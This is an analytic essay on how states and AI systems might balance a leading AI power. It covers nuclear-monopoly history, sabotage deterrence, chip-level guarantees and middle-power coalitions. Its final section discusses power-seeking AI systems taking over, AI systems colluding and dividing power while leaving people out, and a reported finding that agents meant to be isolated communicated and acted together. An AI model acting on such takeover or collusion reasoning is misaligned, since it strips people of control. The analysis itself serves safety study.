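The US nuclear monopoly lasted from the first nuclear test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | American bombs | Combined power (megatons of TNT) |
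|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |

American planners doubted that these bombs could win a war alone. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study of the likely effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities. The report concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Other studies found that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. The United States could therefore have done terrible damage, but its monopoly did not give it the power to impose its will.

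Some officers still wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb or could use one. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider a strategy that allowed for striking first. But preventive war never became official policy, partly because many Americans believed that their country should not attack first. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his post in 1950 after he publicly recommended a preventive war.

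The United States also tried to negotiate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers a series of plans from 1944 to 1946. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither side trusted the other enough to make the first concession.

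Waiting seemed less risky because most Americans expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by Gordin, compares their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Many people kept predicting "five years" as the years passed.

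Those with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too damaged for a project as large as the atomic bomb. He didn't account for Stalin's willingness to put the bomb ahead of civilians' basic needs. Stalin took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and sent prospectors across Central Asia to find uranium. Soviet spies had also obtained important details of the American design. The uranium shortage slowed the project but didn't stop it.

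By the time the United States had enough nuclear bombs to exploit its lead, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. The American stockpile more than tripled in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a bomb, AI can speed up the research that leads to its successor, so an AI lead may widen instead of closing.

AI may also be easier for rivals to steal than the atomic bomb was. Even with the American design, the Soviet Union had to build mines, reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, although running it on a large scale still takes many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

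A breakthrough in AI would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. President Truman announced the first Soviet test less than a month after it happened, but a developer could train a much better model without anyone outside noticing.

In 1945, no country could answer an American nuclear attack with one of its own, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Some of these weapons are on submarines, which may stay hard to find even with AI, because seawater limits how far away a submarine's noise can be usefully detected, however good the sensors, according to the research institute LawAI. AI might still help an attacker hack the systems that transmit launch orders. If nuclear deterrence survives, a leader in AI will find it hard to conquer a nuclear state. But most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, and such weapons offer little protection against economic dominance.

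### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

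Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of action before a rival finishes its project. To make MAIM more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to tell ordinary use from a bid for dominance.

MAIM would avoid one of the main difficulties of balancing, which is that a blocking coalition has to outweigh the leader. A single weaker state might be able to wreck a data centre without persuading other states to join it or matching the leader's AI.

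It would need to know when to act, however. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that had cost much less than its American equivalents. Work spread over many laboratories is also hard to watch, and spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A rapid breakthrough might leave no time to respond.

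False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a real bid for dominance in a given year. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only 14 per cent of alarms would then be real, so a state that always acted on them would usually attack a rival that was not bidding for dominance. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would make 62 per cent of alarms real.

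More factions would raise the risk of a mistaken attack. If five states could each sabotage the leader, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack that year would be 23 per cent.

Critics also doubt that the threat can stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they and Matthew Rendall find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very fast,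 as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a fair defence of better communication between rivals, but a weaker one of relying on sabotage, because communication does not solve the problem of detecting a secret breakthrough.

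*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Few countries besides the United States and China are likely to meet both conditions, so MAIM would offer most others little protection unless one of those two acted on their behalf.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making AI projects harder to disrupt instead. Frelinger and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that greater resilience could deter conflict without slowing American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. But a leader whose projects can survive any attack is harder to stop, so rivals would have to trust its intentions more.

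### Restraint by the leader

A leader could try to discourage an attack by convincing its rivals that it will not threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might do this. The leader would give up certain uses of its power but keep increasing it, unlike a faction that stops growing because it fears a coalition.

How much the leader has to reassure its rivals depends on what they believe. Suppose the United States leads, and a rival thinks that war would be a fifth as bad as losing its independence and that an attack would certainly stop the American project. The rival will attack if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 20 per cent. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of that advantage being abused is below 20 per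 cent.

If the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then obtain it, the overall chance is 25 per cent. The rival will hold back as long as it puts the chance that the United States would abuse the advantage below 80 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more practical under realistic uncertainty than it first appears. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

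They divide the possible measures into two kinds:

- *Costly signals* are actions that an aggressive state would find too expensive to imitate, or that would make it costly to break a promise later. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, and lose credibility by breaking the promise.
- *Foreclosure guarantees* make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten other countries' survival, even if it later wants to.

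They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide AI models' behaviour, and changing who in government may use the most capable systems.

The main objection is that a promise made now may not bind a much more powerful country later. A loss of reputation that matters to the United States today could seem trivial compared with the gains from dominating everyone else. American intentions could also change, because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious. Factions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model cannot make binding promises either.

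American leaders have not publicly emphasized restraint. Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took this literally would have more reason to try to stop the United States from winning.

### Joining an allied project

Allies could ask for a share of control over the leader's AI instead of trying to build AI that matches it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train the most advanced models together at highly secure sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project, attract more money if that succeeded, gradually absorb the remaining projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield thinks such a project could be more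 legitimate and harder to misuse than one led by a company or a single state.

The voting rules would determine whether the allies could restrain the United States. If the United States had 60 per cent of the votes, it could make every decision alone under simple majority rule. If decisions required two thirds, the allies could block any proposal by voting together, but the United States could pass it by winning over a single ally with 7 per cent of the votes. It could offer that ally a separate deal, as Qin did to break up alliances.

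Votes would also matter less if the data centres were in the United States. An American government that ignored a vote would still have the chips and the models, while the allies would have closed or merged their own projects. The allies would be safer if some of the data centres, and the staff able to run them, were in their own countries.

Some supporters of a US-led coalition have a more ambitious plan, according to Amadori and colleagues. The coalition would first make sure it wins the AI race, then offer China and other rivals a deal. It would share the benefits of AI and not interfere in its rivals' affairs, and in return they would accept limits on their own AI development.

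China would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise at the moment when the coalition no longer needed China's cooperation. If Chinese leaders expected the coalition to break its promise, they would have a reason to disrupt its projects before it won. The offer would be more credible if it came earlier, with guarantees that the coalition could not easily withdraw.

### Giving several states control over the chips

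*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests building such guarantees into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, without revealing trade secrets, and could block work that broke agreed rules. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

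States could use these chips in two ways to limit a leader's power:

- The chips could refuse to start a very large training run unless several states had approved it.
- The leader could install its model on chips in another country, which could use the model privately but not copy or change it. The leader could not withdraw access later.

Guaranteed access would have helped American allies when Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable. But chips that need regular software updates to keep working would give power to whoever supplied the updates. Such chips would protect access only if there were also a rule that nobody could ever block certain uses, which Petrie and colleagues list as an option.

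A veto protects each state but makes agreement harder. Suppose five states share control and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing a reasonable request. If all five must agree, the group will block 41 per cent of such requests. If any three can approve a request, the group will block less than 1 per cent, but three states could approve a project that threatened the other two.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses a related arrangement in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so each could halt development by withholding its key. He does not assume that this arrangement will be available when states first sign an agreement, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

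The technology would have to resist governments with enormous resources. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions might be less secure. Existing chips would lack these controls, and Barnett warns that states might hide chips by smuggling or stockpiling them.

Hidden chips would become more useful as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a state with a tenth of the computing power needed today could reach the same level in seven months to two years. Controls on chips would delay such a state, but the states using them would have to keep tightening the limits.

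### Whether middle powers could match the leaders

The term "middle power" has no agreed definition, but in discussions of AI it usually means a fairly wealthy country other than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either leader, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. They could share the cost of computing capacity, train models together or bargain as a group for access to other countries' models.

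There is no complete count of computing capacity by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but the American share is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

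| Coalition | Share of capacity | Growth needed to match China | Growth needed to match the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the other countries' capacity | 5% | 3 times | 15 times |
| All the other countries | 10% | 1.5 times | 7.5 times |
| All the other countries and China | 25% | – | 3 times |

On these figures, the other countries together could plausibly catch up with China but not soon with the United States. If their capacity doubled every six months and America's every twelve, they would need almost three years to match the United States. Even with China's help they would start well behind, so computing capacity does not meet the argument's first condition, that no faction is already near half of all power. The condition may still hold for power as a whole, since the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output.

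The table probably makes the middle powers look stronger than they are, because American companies own many of the data centres in other countries. The US government could put pressure on those companies in a dispute.

Money is a smaller obstacle than agreement. Countries other than the United States and China together produce over $60 trillion a year, so half a per cent of their output would be about $300 billion a year. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 would need a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

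Actual plans are much smaller. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to support up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, all five would provide 1.25 million H100 equivalents, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) suggests that European countries could expand their capacity and find new suppliers through partnerships in the Gulf. That would reduce Europe's reliance on American cloud companies, but not on American chip designs.

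#### What the leaders need from other countries

Middle powers have a stronger position in the supply of chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on an international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

| Place | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and have no other maker |
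| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most of the leading AI chips |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| Japan | Specialised chip-making equipment and materials |

In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, these suppliers are essential despite having little computing capacity, because they have something that both leaders want. Withholding it would not let them match the United States, but it could slow the growth of American capacity. If that capacity would otherwise double in a year, a complete halt to new chips would leave it at half the expected level at the end of that year. Existing chips would keep running, though, and American researchers could keep improving their algorithms. Withholding ASML's machines would take longer to have an effect, because factories could keep using the ones they already had.

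The suppliers have strong reasons not to try to stop American AI development. American companies are among their best customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. ASML also depends on American parts, which gives Washington some control over its exports. So far these countries have used their position mainly against China. The Dutch government, for example, has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there. The suppliers could more credibly use their position to bargain with the United States for guaranteed access to AI than to stop American development.

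### What states had done by late 2026

The largest new agreement brought nine American partners closer to the leader, the United States. In November 2026 the ten countries signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains, as part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories aim to coordinate how they protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are also deepening their cooperation with the United States, which wants to reduce China's advantage in technology, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

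American policy has given allies reasons both to join and to worry. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, but the Trump administration dropped the plan four months later. The order restricting Claude Fable in June 2026 covered citizens of both allied and rival countries. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, published that September, McElroy (2026) urged middle powers to find a workaround and thought similar ideas lay behind Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe.

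Some European countries are building shared AI capabilities. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an international centre for AI in defence, which will share good practice, try to anticipate advances and develop practical solutions (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026). Norway and Britain agreed in the same month to explore joint testing of AI and secure computing for public services (Teige, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*, 2026). Many other governments have concentrated on regulation, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares.

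China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

These actions can be classified only roughly, because governments often have several motives. The table treats the United States as the strongest faction in AI.

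| Action | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partners sign the Pax Silica declaration | Bandwagoning | They side with the leader, though some may see themselves as balancing against China |
| Israel, the UAE and Qatar deepen cooperation with Washington | Bandwagoning | They move closer to the leader and can hope for better access to its technology |
| Europe plans AI gigafactories | Internal balancing | They would reduce dependence on American capacity, but on a small scale |
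| Five European states set up a defence centre | Weak balancing | They build up their own abilities without openly opposing any leader |
| Norway and Britain explore testing and secure computing | Weak balancing at most | Secure computing could reduce dependence, but testing adds little power |
| Countries regulate AI without building much capacity | Buck-passing, if they expect the United States and China to restrain each other | They leave the cost of matching the leaders to others |
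| China drafts export controls | Internal balancing | China protects technology that it needs to compete with the United States |

Levy and Thompson found that states ally with leading sea powers more often than against them, and the Pax Silica partners' choice resembles this pattern. The United States offers its partners trade and protection, and most of them have no reason to fear an American invasion. Their choice is bandwagoning by Kaufman and colleagues' definition, even for partners that fear China more than the United States. Japan, which signed the first Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, might reasonably reply that China is the greater danger to it.

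Chinese open-weight models remain an alternative if Washington restricts access, and the exemptions in China's draft preserve much of it for now. If China later restricted its best open-weight models too, middle powers could no longer count on competition between the leaders for access and would have a stronger reason to pay for their own capacity.

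## AI systems checking other AI systems

In the cases so far, every faction has been a person or a group of people, and AI has been something they use. AI systems that pursued their own goals could be factions too. If there were many capable systems with different makers and goals, the others might resist one that tried to seize control. Some might resist because they cared about people, and others because its control would interfere with their own goals.

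### One aligned system in ten

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves until they are superintelligent. In their scenario, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for people. They tentatively prefer the second outcome.

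Whether they are right depends on how many advocates people need. The table assumes that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'.

| Number of systems | At least one is aligned | More than half are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

More systems make people safer if a few aligned ones can protect them, but less safe if protection takes a majority.

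Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that people could keep some influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small states do in international politics. People would have to be what Niou and Ordeshook call essential, meaning able to turn some losing coalition into a winning one. If two AI factions each held 48 per cent of all power and people held 4 per cent, people could give either faction a majority. But if three AI factions held 32 per cent each, any two would have a majority, and people's 4 per cent would never make a difference. Adding an AI faction can therefore leave people with no bargaining power.

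Rival systems might also fight a long war that kills human bystanders, even if many of the systems were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling on a single system could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough.

### What decides whether one system dominates

The basic model has a leader that attacks as soon as it can and a follower that tries to defend itself. The attack takes time *A* to prepare, the defence takes time *D*, and the follower starts a time *L* after the leader. The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*.

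If the attack takes 30 days, the follower lags by 15 days and its defence takes 3 days, the follower is ready on day 18 and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60 days, the leader wins before the follower can respond. A four-month lag, about the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026, would let the leader win unless its attack took longer than four months.

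Attacks may also be quicker to prepare than defences. In hacking, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, though a defender who invests enough to find nearly all the flaws can gain the advantage. However, Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that rivals need only enough power to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate.

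In a later version of the model, systems choose whether to attack. Suppose a system values victory at 1, peace at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It should attack whenever its chance of success is above 17 per cent. If it values a failed attack at 0, it needs a chance above 50 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want failed attacks to leave the attacker worse off, for example by having the surviving systems stop trading with it.

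Having more systems also discourages attacks, because an attacker has to defeat all the others to dominate. If it has an 80 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 33 per cent if there are five and 11 per cent if there are ten. With more systems, each one faces more possible attackers, so it has more reason to spend its resources on defence.

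Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect, since a system that attacks without realizing it is behind may be destroyed first. In ordinary balancing, by contrast, factions need to know who the leader is. However, each system in the model acts alone and defends only itself, so the model can explain how several systems might survive but not why any of them would protect people.

Having more projects that build such systems also makes it harder to agree not to build them, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones. If the systems are very different, a method that aligns one may not work on another.

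### Brin's proposal

The science fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to hold one another accountable. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition among the powerful has ever restrained them, as when lawyers oppose lawyers and companies oppose companies. He thinks people will soon be too slow to catch AI systems that lie or cheat, but that other AI systems could catch them. His proposal resembles Madison's plan to make ambition counteract ambition.

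Brin rejects three common pictures of the future. If a few companies and governments control all AI, the result resembles feudalism. If AI systems copy themselves everywhere, it resembles chaos, and if they merge into one, it resembles despotism. He would instead encourage AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength:

- Each system above a certain level of ability would have a registered identity, tied to a record in a particular piece of hardware. Brin calls this record a "Soul Kernel".
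- Other systems and people could check the record, and would refuse to do business with any system that had none.
- A less capable system would need a more capable, registered one to vouch for it.
- Systems that exposed wrongdoing would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power.

He thinks people and companies could start refusing business faster than governments could pass laws. He doesn't specify how a court for AI systems would work, and says he doesn't know whether the whole plan would work. Brin (2026) makes the same case for rivalry and contrasts it with state regulation, "kill switches" and attempts to teach AI systems ethics.

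The rewards could undermine the equality that the plan needs. A system that was very good at exposing others would gain processing power, which would make it even better at exposing them, until it became a threat to the others. It might also invent accusations that people could not check. People would have to limit the rewards and judge the evidence, so they would still need some power over the systems.

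Registration would help show which system took an action, but it can't make systems independent. A thousand copies of one model could each be registered separately and still have the same goals.

### How alike AI systems are

Advanced AI systems can be expected to be alike for several reasons. Training a model costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations will use copies of a few models. Those that train their own will probably imitate what has already worked. Developers also use existing AI to build its successors, which may then inherit its goals and flaws. If all systems come from one design, they may all be aligned or all be misaligned. People would then have only the 10 per cent chance in the table's first row, however many copies existed.

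Sceptics reply that developers can give models with the same basic design very different final training. Similar systems can also be on opposite sides, as British and German fighter planes were in the Second World War. Two copies of a model might oppose each other if they served different owners or if each tried to gain resources for itself.

Goals are difficult to measure, but researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different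 companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such overlap into an effective number of independent models. If *k* models have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they provide as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. On one test, nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

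| Number of models | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.39 | Correlation 1 (identical errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.39, any number of models is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Ten people answering the same kinds of question would be equivalent to an estimated 4 to 6 independent votes, though this is a rough figure. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may differ, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives reason to doubt that better models will be more independent.

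Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often two of 15 open-weight models accepted the same false claim. In one comparison, pairs from different model families had an error correlation of 0.26, versus 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the different-family pairs accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims together, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

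If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation *r*, the fraction of false claims that both accept is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20 per cent, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this fraction from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving *p* while keeping *r* at 0.36 reduces it from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent. An accurate checker can therefore be more useful than one that merely makes different mistakes.

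Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. This finding rests on only 17 problems, but joint failures matter most for protection against a takeover. If five rivals share a weakness, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of beating one of them has an 80 per cent chance of beating all five, instead of the 33 per cent it would have if their failures were independent.

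Variety still has some value. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by twelve models often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among them brought less than half the gain expected from independent models, but mixing models worked better than using one model repeatedly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that, among 38 models, those that produced their outputs in similar ways tended to be wrong in similar ways. Groups of models chosen to differ in this respect agreed on a wrong answer less often.

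All these studies are about mistakes, and two systems can make the same mistakes while having opposite goals. The results are therefore better evidence on whether other AI systems would detect a bid for control, or be vulnerable to the same attack, than on whether their goals would lead them to resist.

### Settlements that leave people out

Even AI systems with different goals might prefer a bargain to a fight. They could divide power among themselves, much as Prussia, Austria and Russia kept a balance with one another by dividing up Poland. No single system would dominate, but people would lose all control.

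AI systems might be unusually good at such bargains. If they could make unbreakable promises to each other, they might pool their goals and act almost as a single system. In the models of Wagner and of Acemoglu and colleagues, binding agreements among some factions make the others less safe. Cooperation can also arise where developers try to prevent it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated and acted together.

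Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would bargain successfully. Each would have reason to hide its true strength, and the leading system could accept a concession and then attack anyway. This is only partly reassuring, because systems that can't trust one another are more likely to fight, and may not keep promises to people either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow that large gains from trade could make agreements hold.

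A second reply is that aligned systems would insist on including people. This works if the other systems need the aligned systems' agreement. If aligned systems hold a tenth of all power and the other systems can form a majority without them, those systems may leave out both people and the aligned systems.

People could also try to make themselves worth including. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, worry that people and AI systems with conflicting goals could end up in violent conflict. They propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides gain more from trading than from fighting. Such rights would be most useful while AI systems still need people to run power stations, factories and data centres. Once machines can do that work, people will have less to offer, and systems that no longer need them may ignore the law that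 protects both sides.

### Whether many systems would protect human values

A deeper doubt is that a future divided among many AI systems could be as bad for people as a future under one. Two sets of values that differ only slightly may lead to similar actions in ordinary life, but to very different ones when a superintelligence can reshape the world to suit its values as fully as possible. If one system wants to fill the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, dividing the universe among them produces more variety but nothing that people value.

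On this view, having many systems helps only if at least one has values close enough to people's and keeps enough power to act on them. The 10 per cent thought experiment assumes that a tenth of systems have such values. If only a very narrow range of values is close enough, the true share could be far smaller.

One reply is that rivals would stop any system from pursuing its values to an extreme. This is plausible, but it is hard to find a concrete example where such limits would lead to a good outcome for people whose values had no share of power. A stronger reply is that small errors in a system's values may not ruin the outcome. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty or helpfulness has values much closer to people's than one that wants paperclips, and it might leave them much of what they care about.

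Having many systems could also make a takeover less attractive. Suppose a system would gain 100 units of value from controlling everything and 15 from living peacefully with people. It would benefit from taking over alone, but if it needed nine equal partners, its share would be only 10, so it would do better to live peacefully. Madison relied on the same obstacle to restrain factions in a large republic. Copies of one model with identical goals would not face this obstacle, because each would value the others' shares as much as its own.
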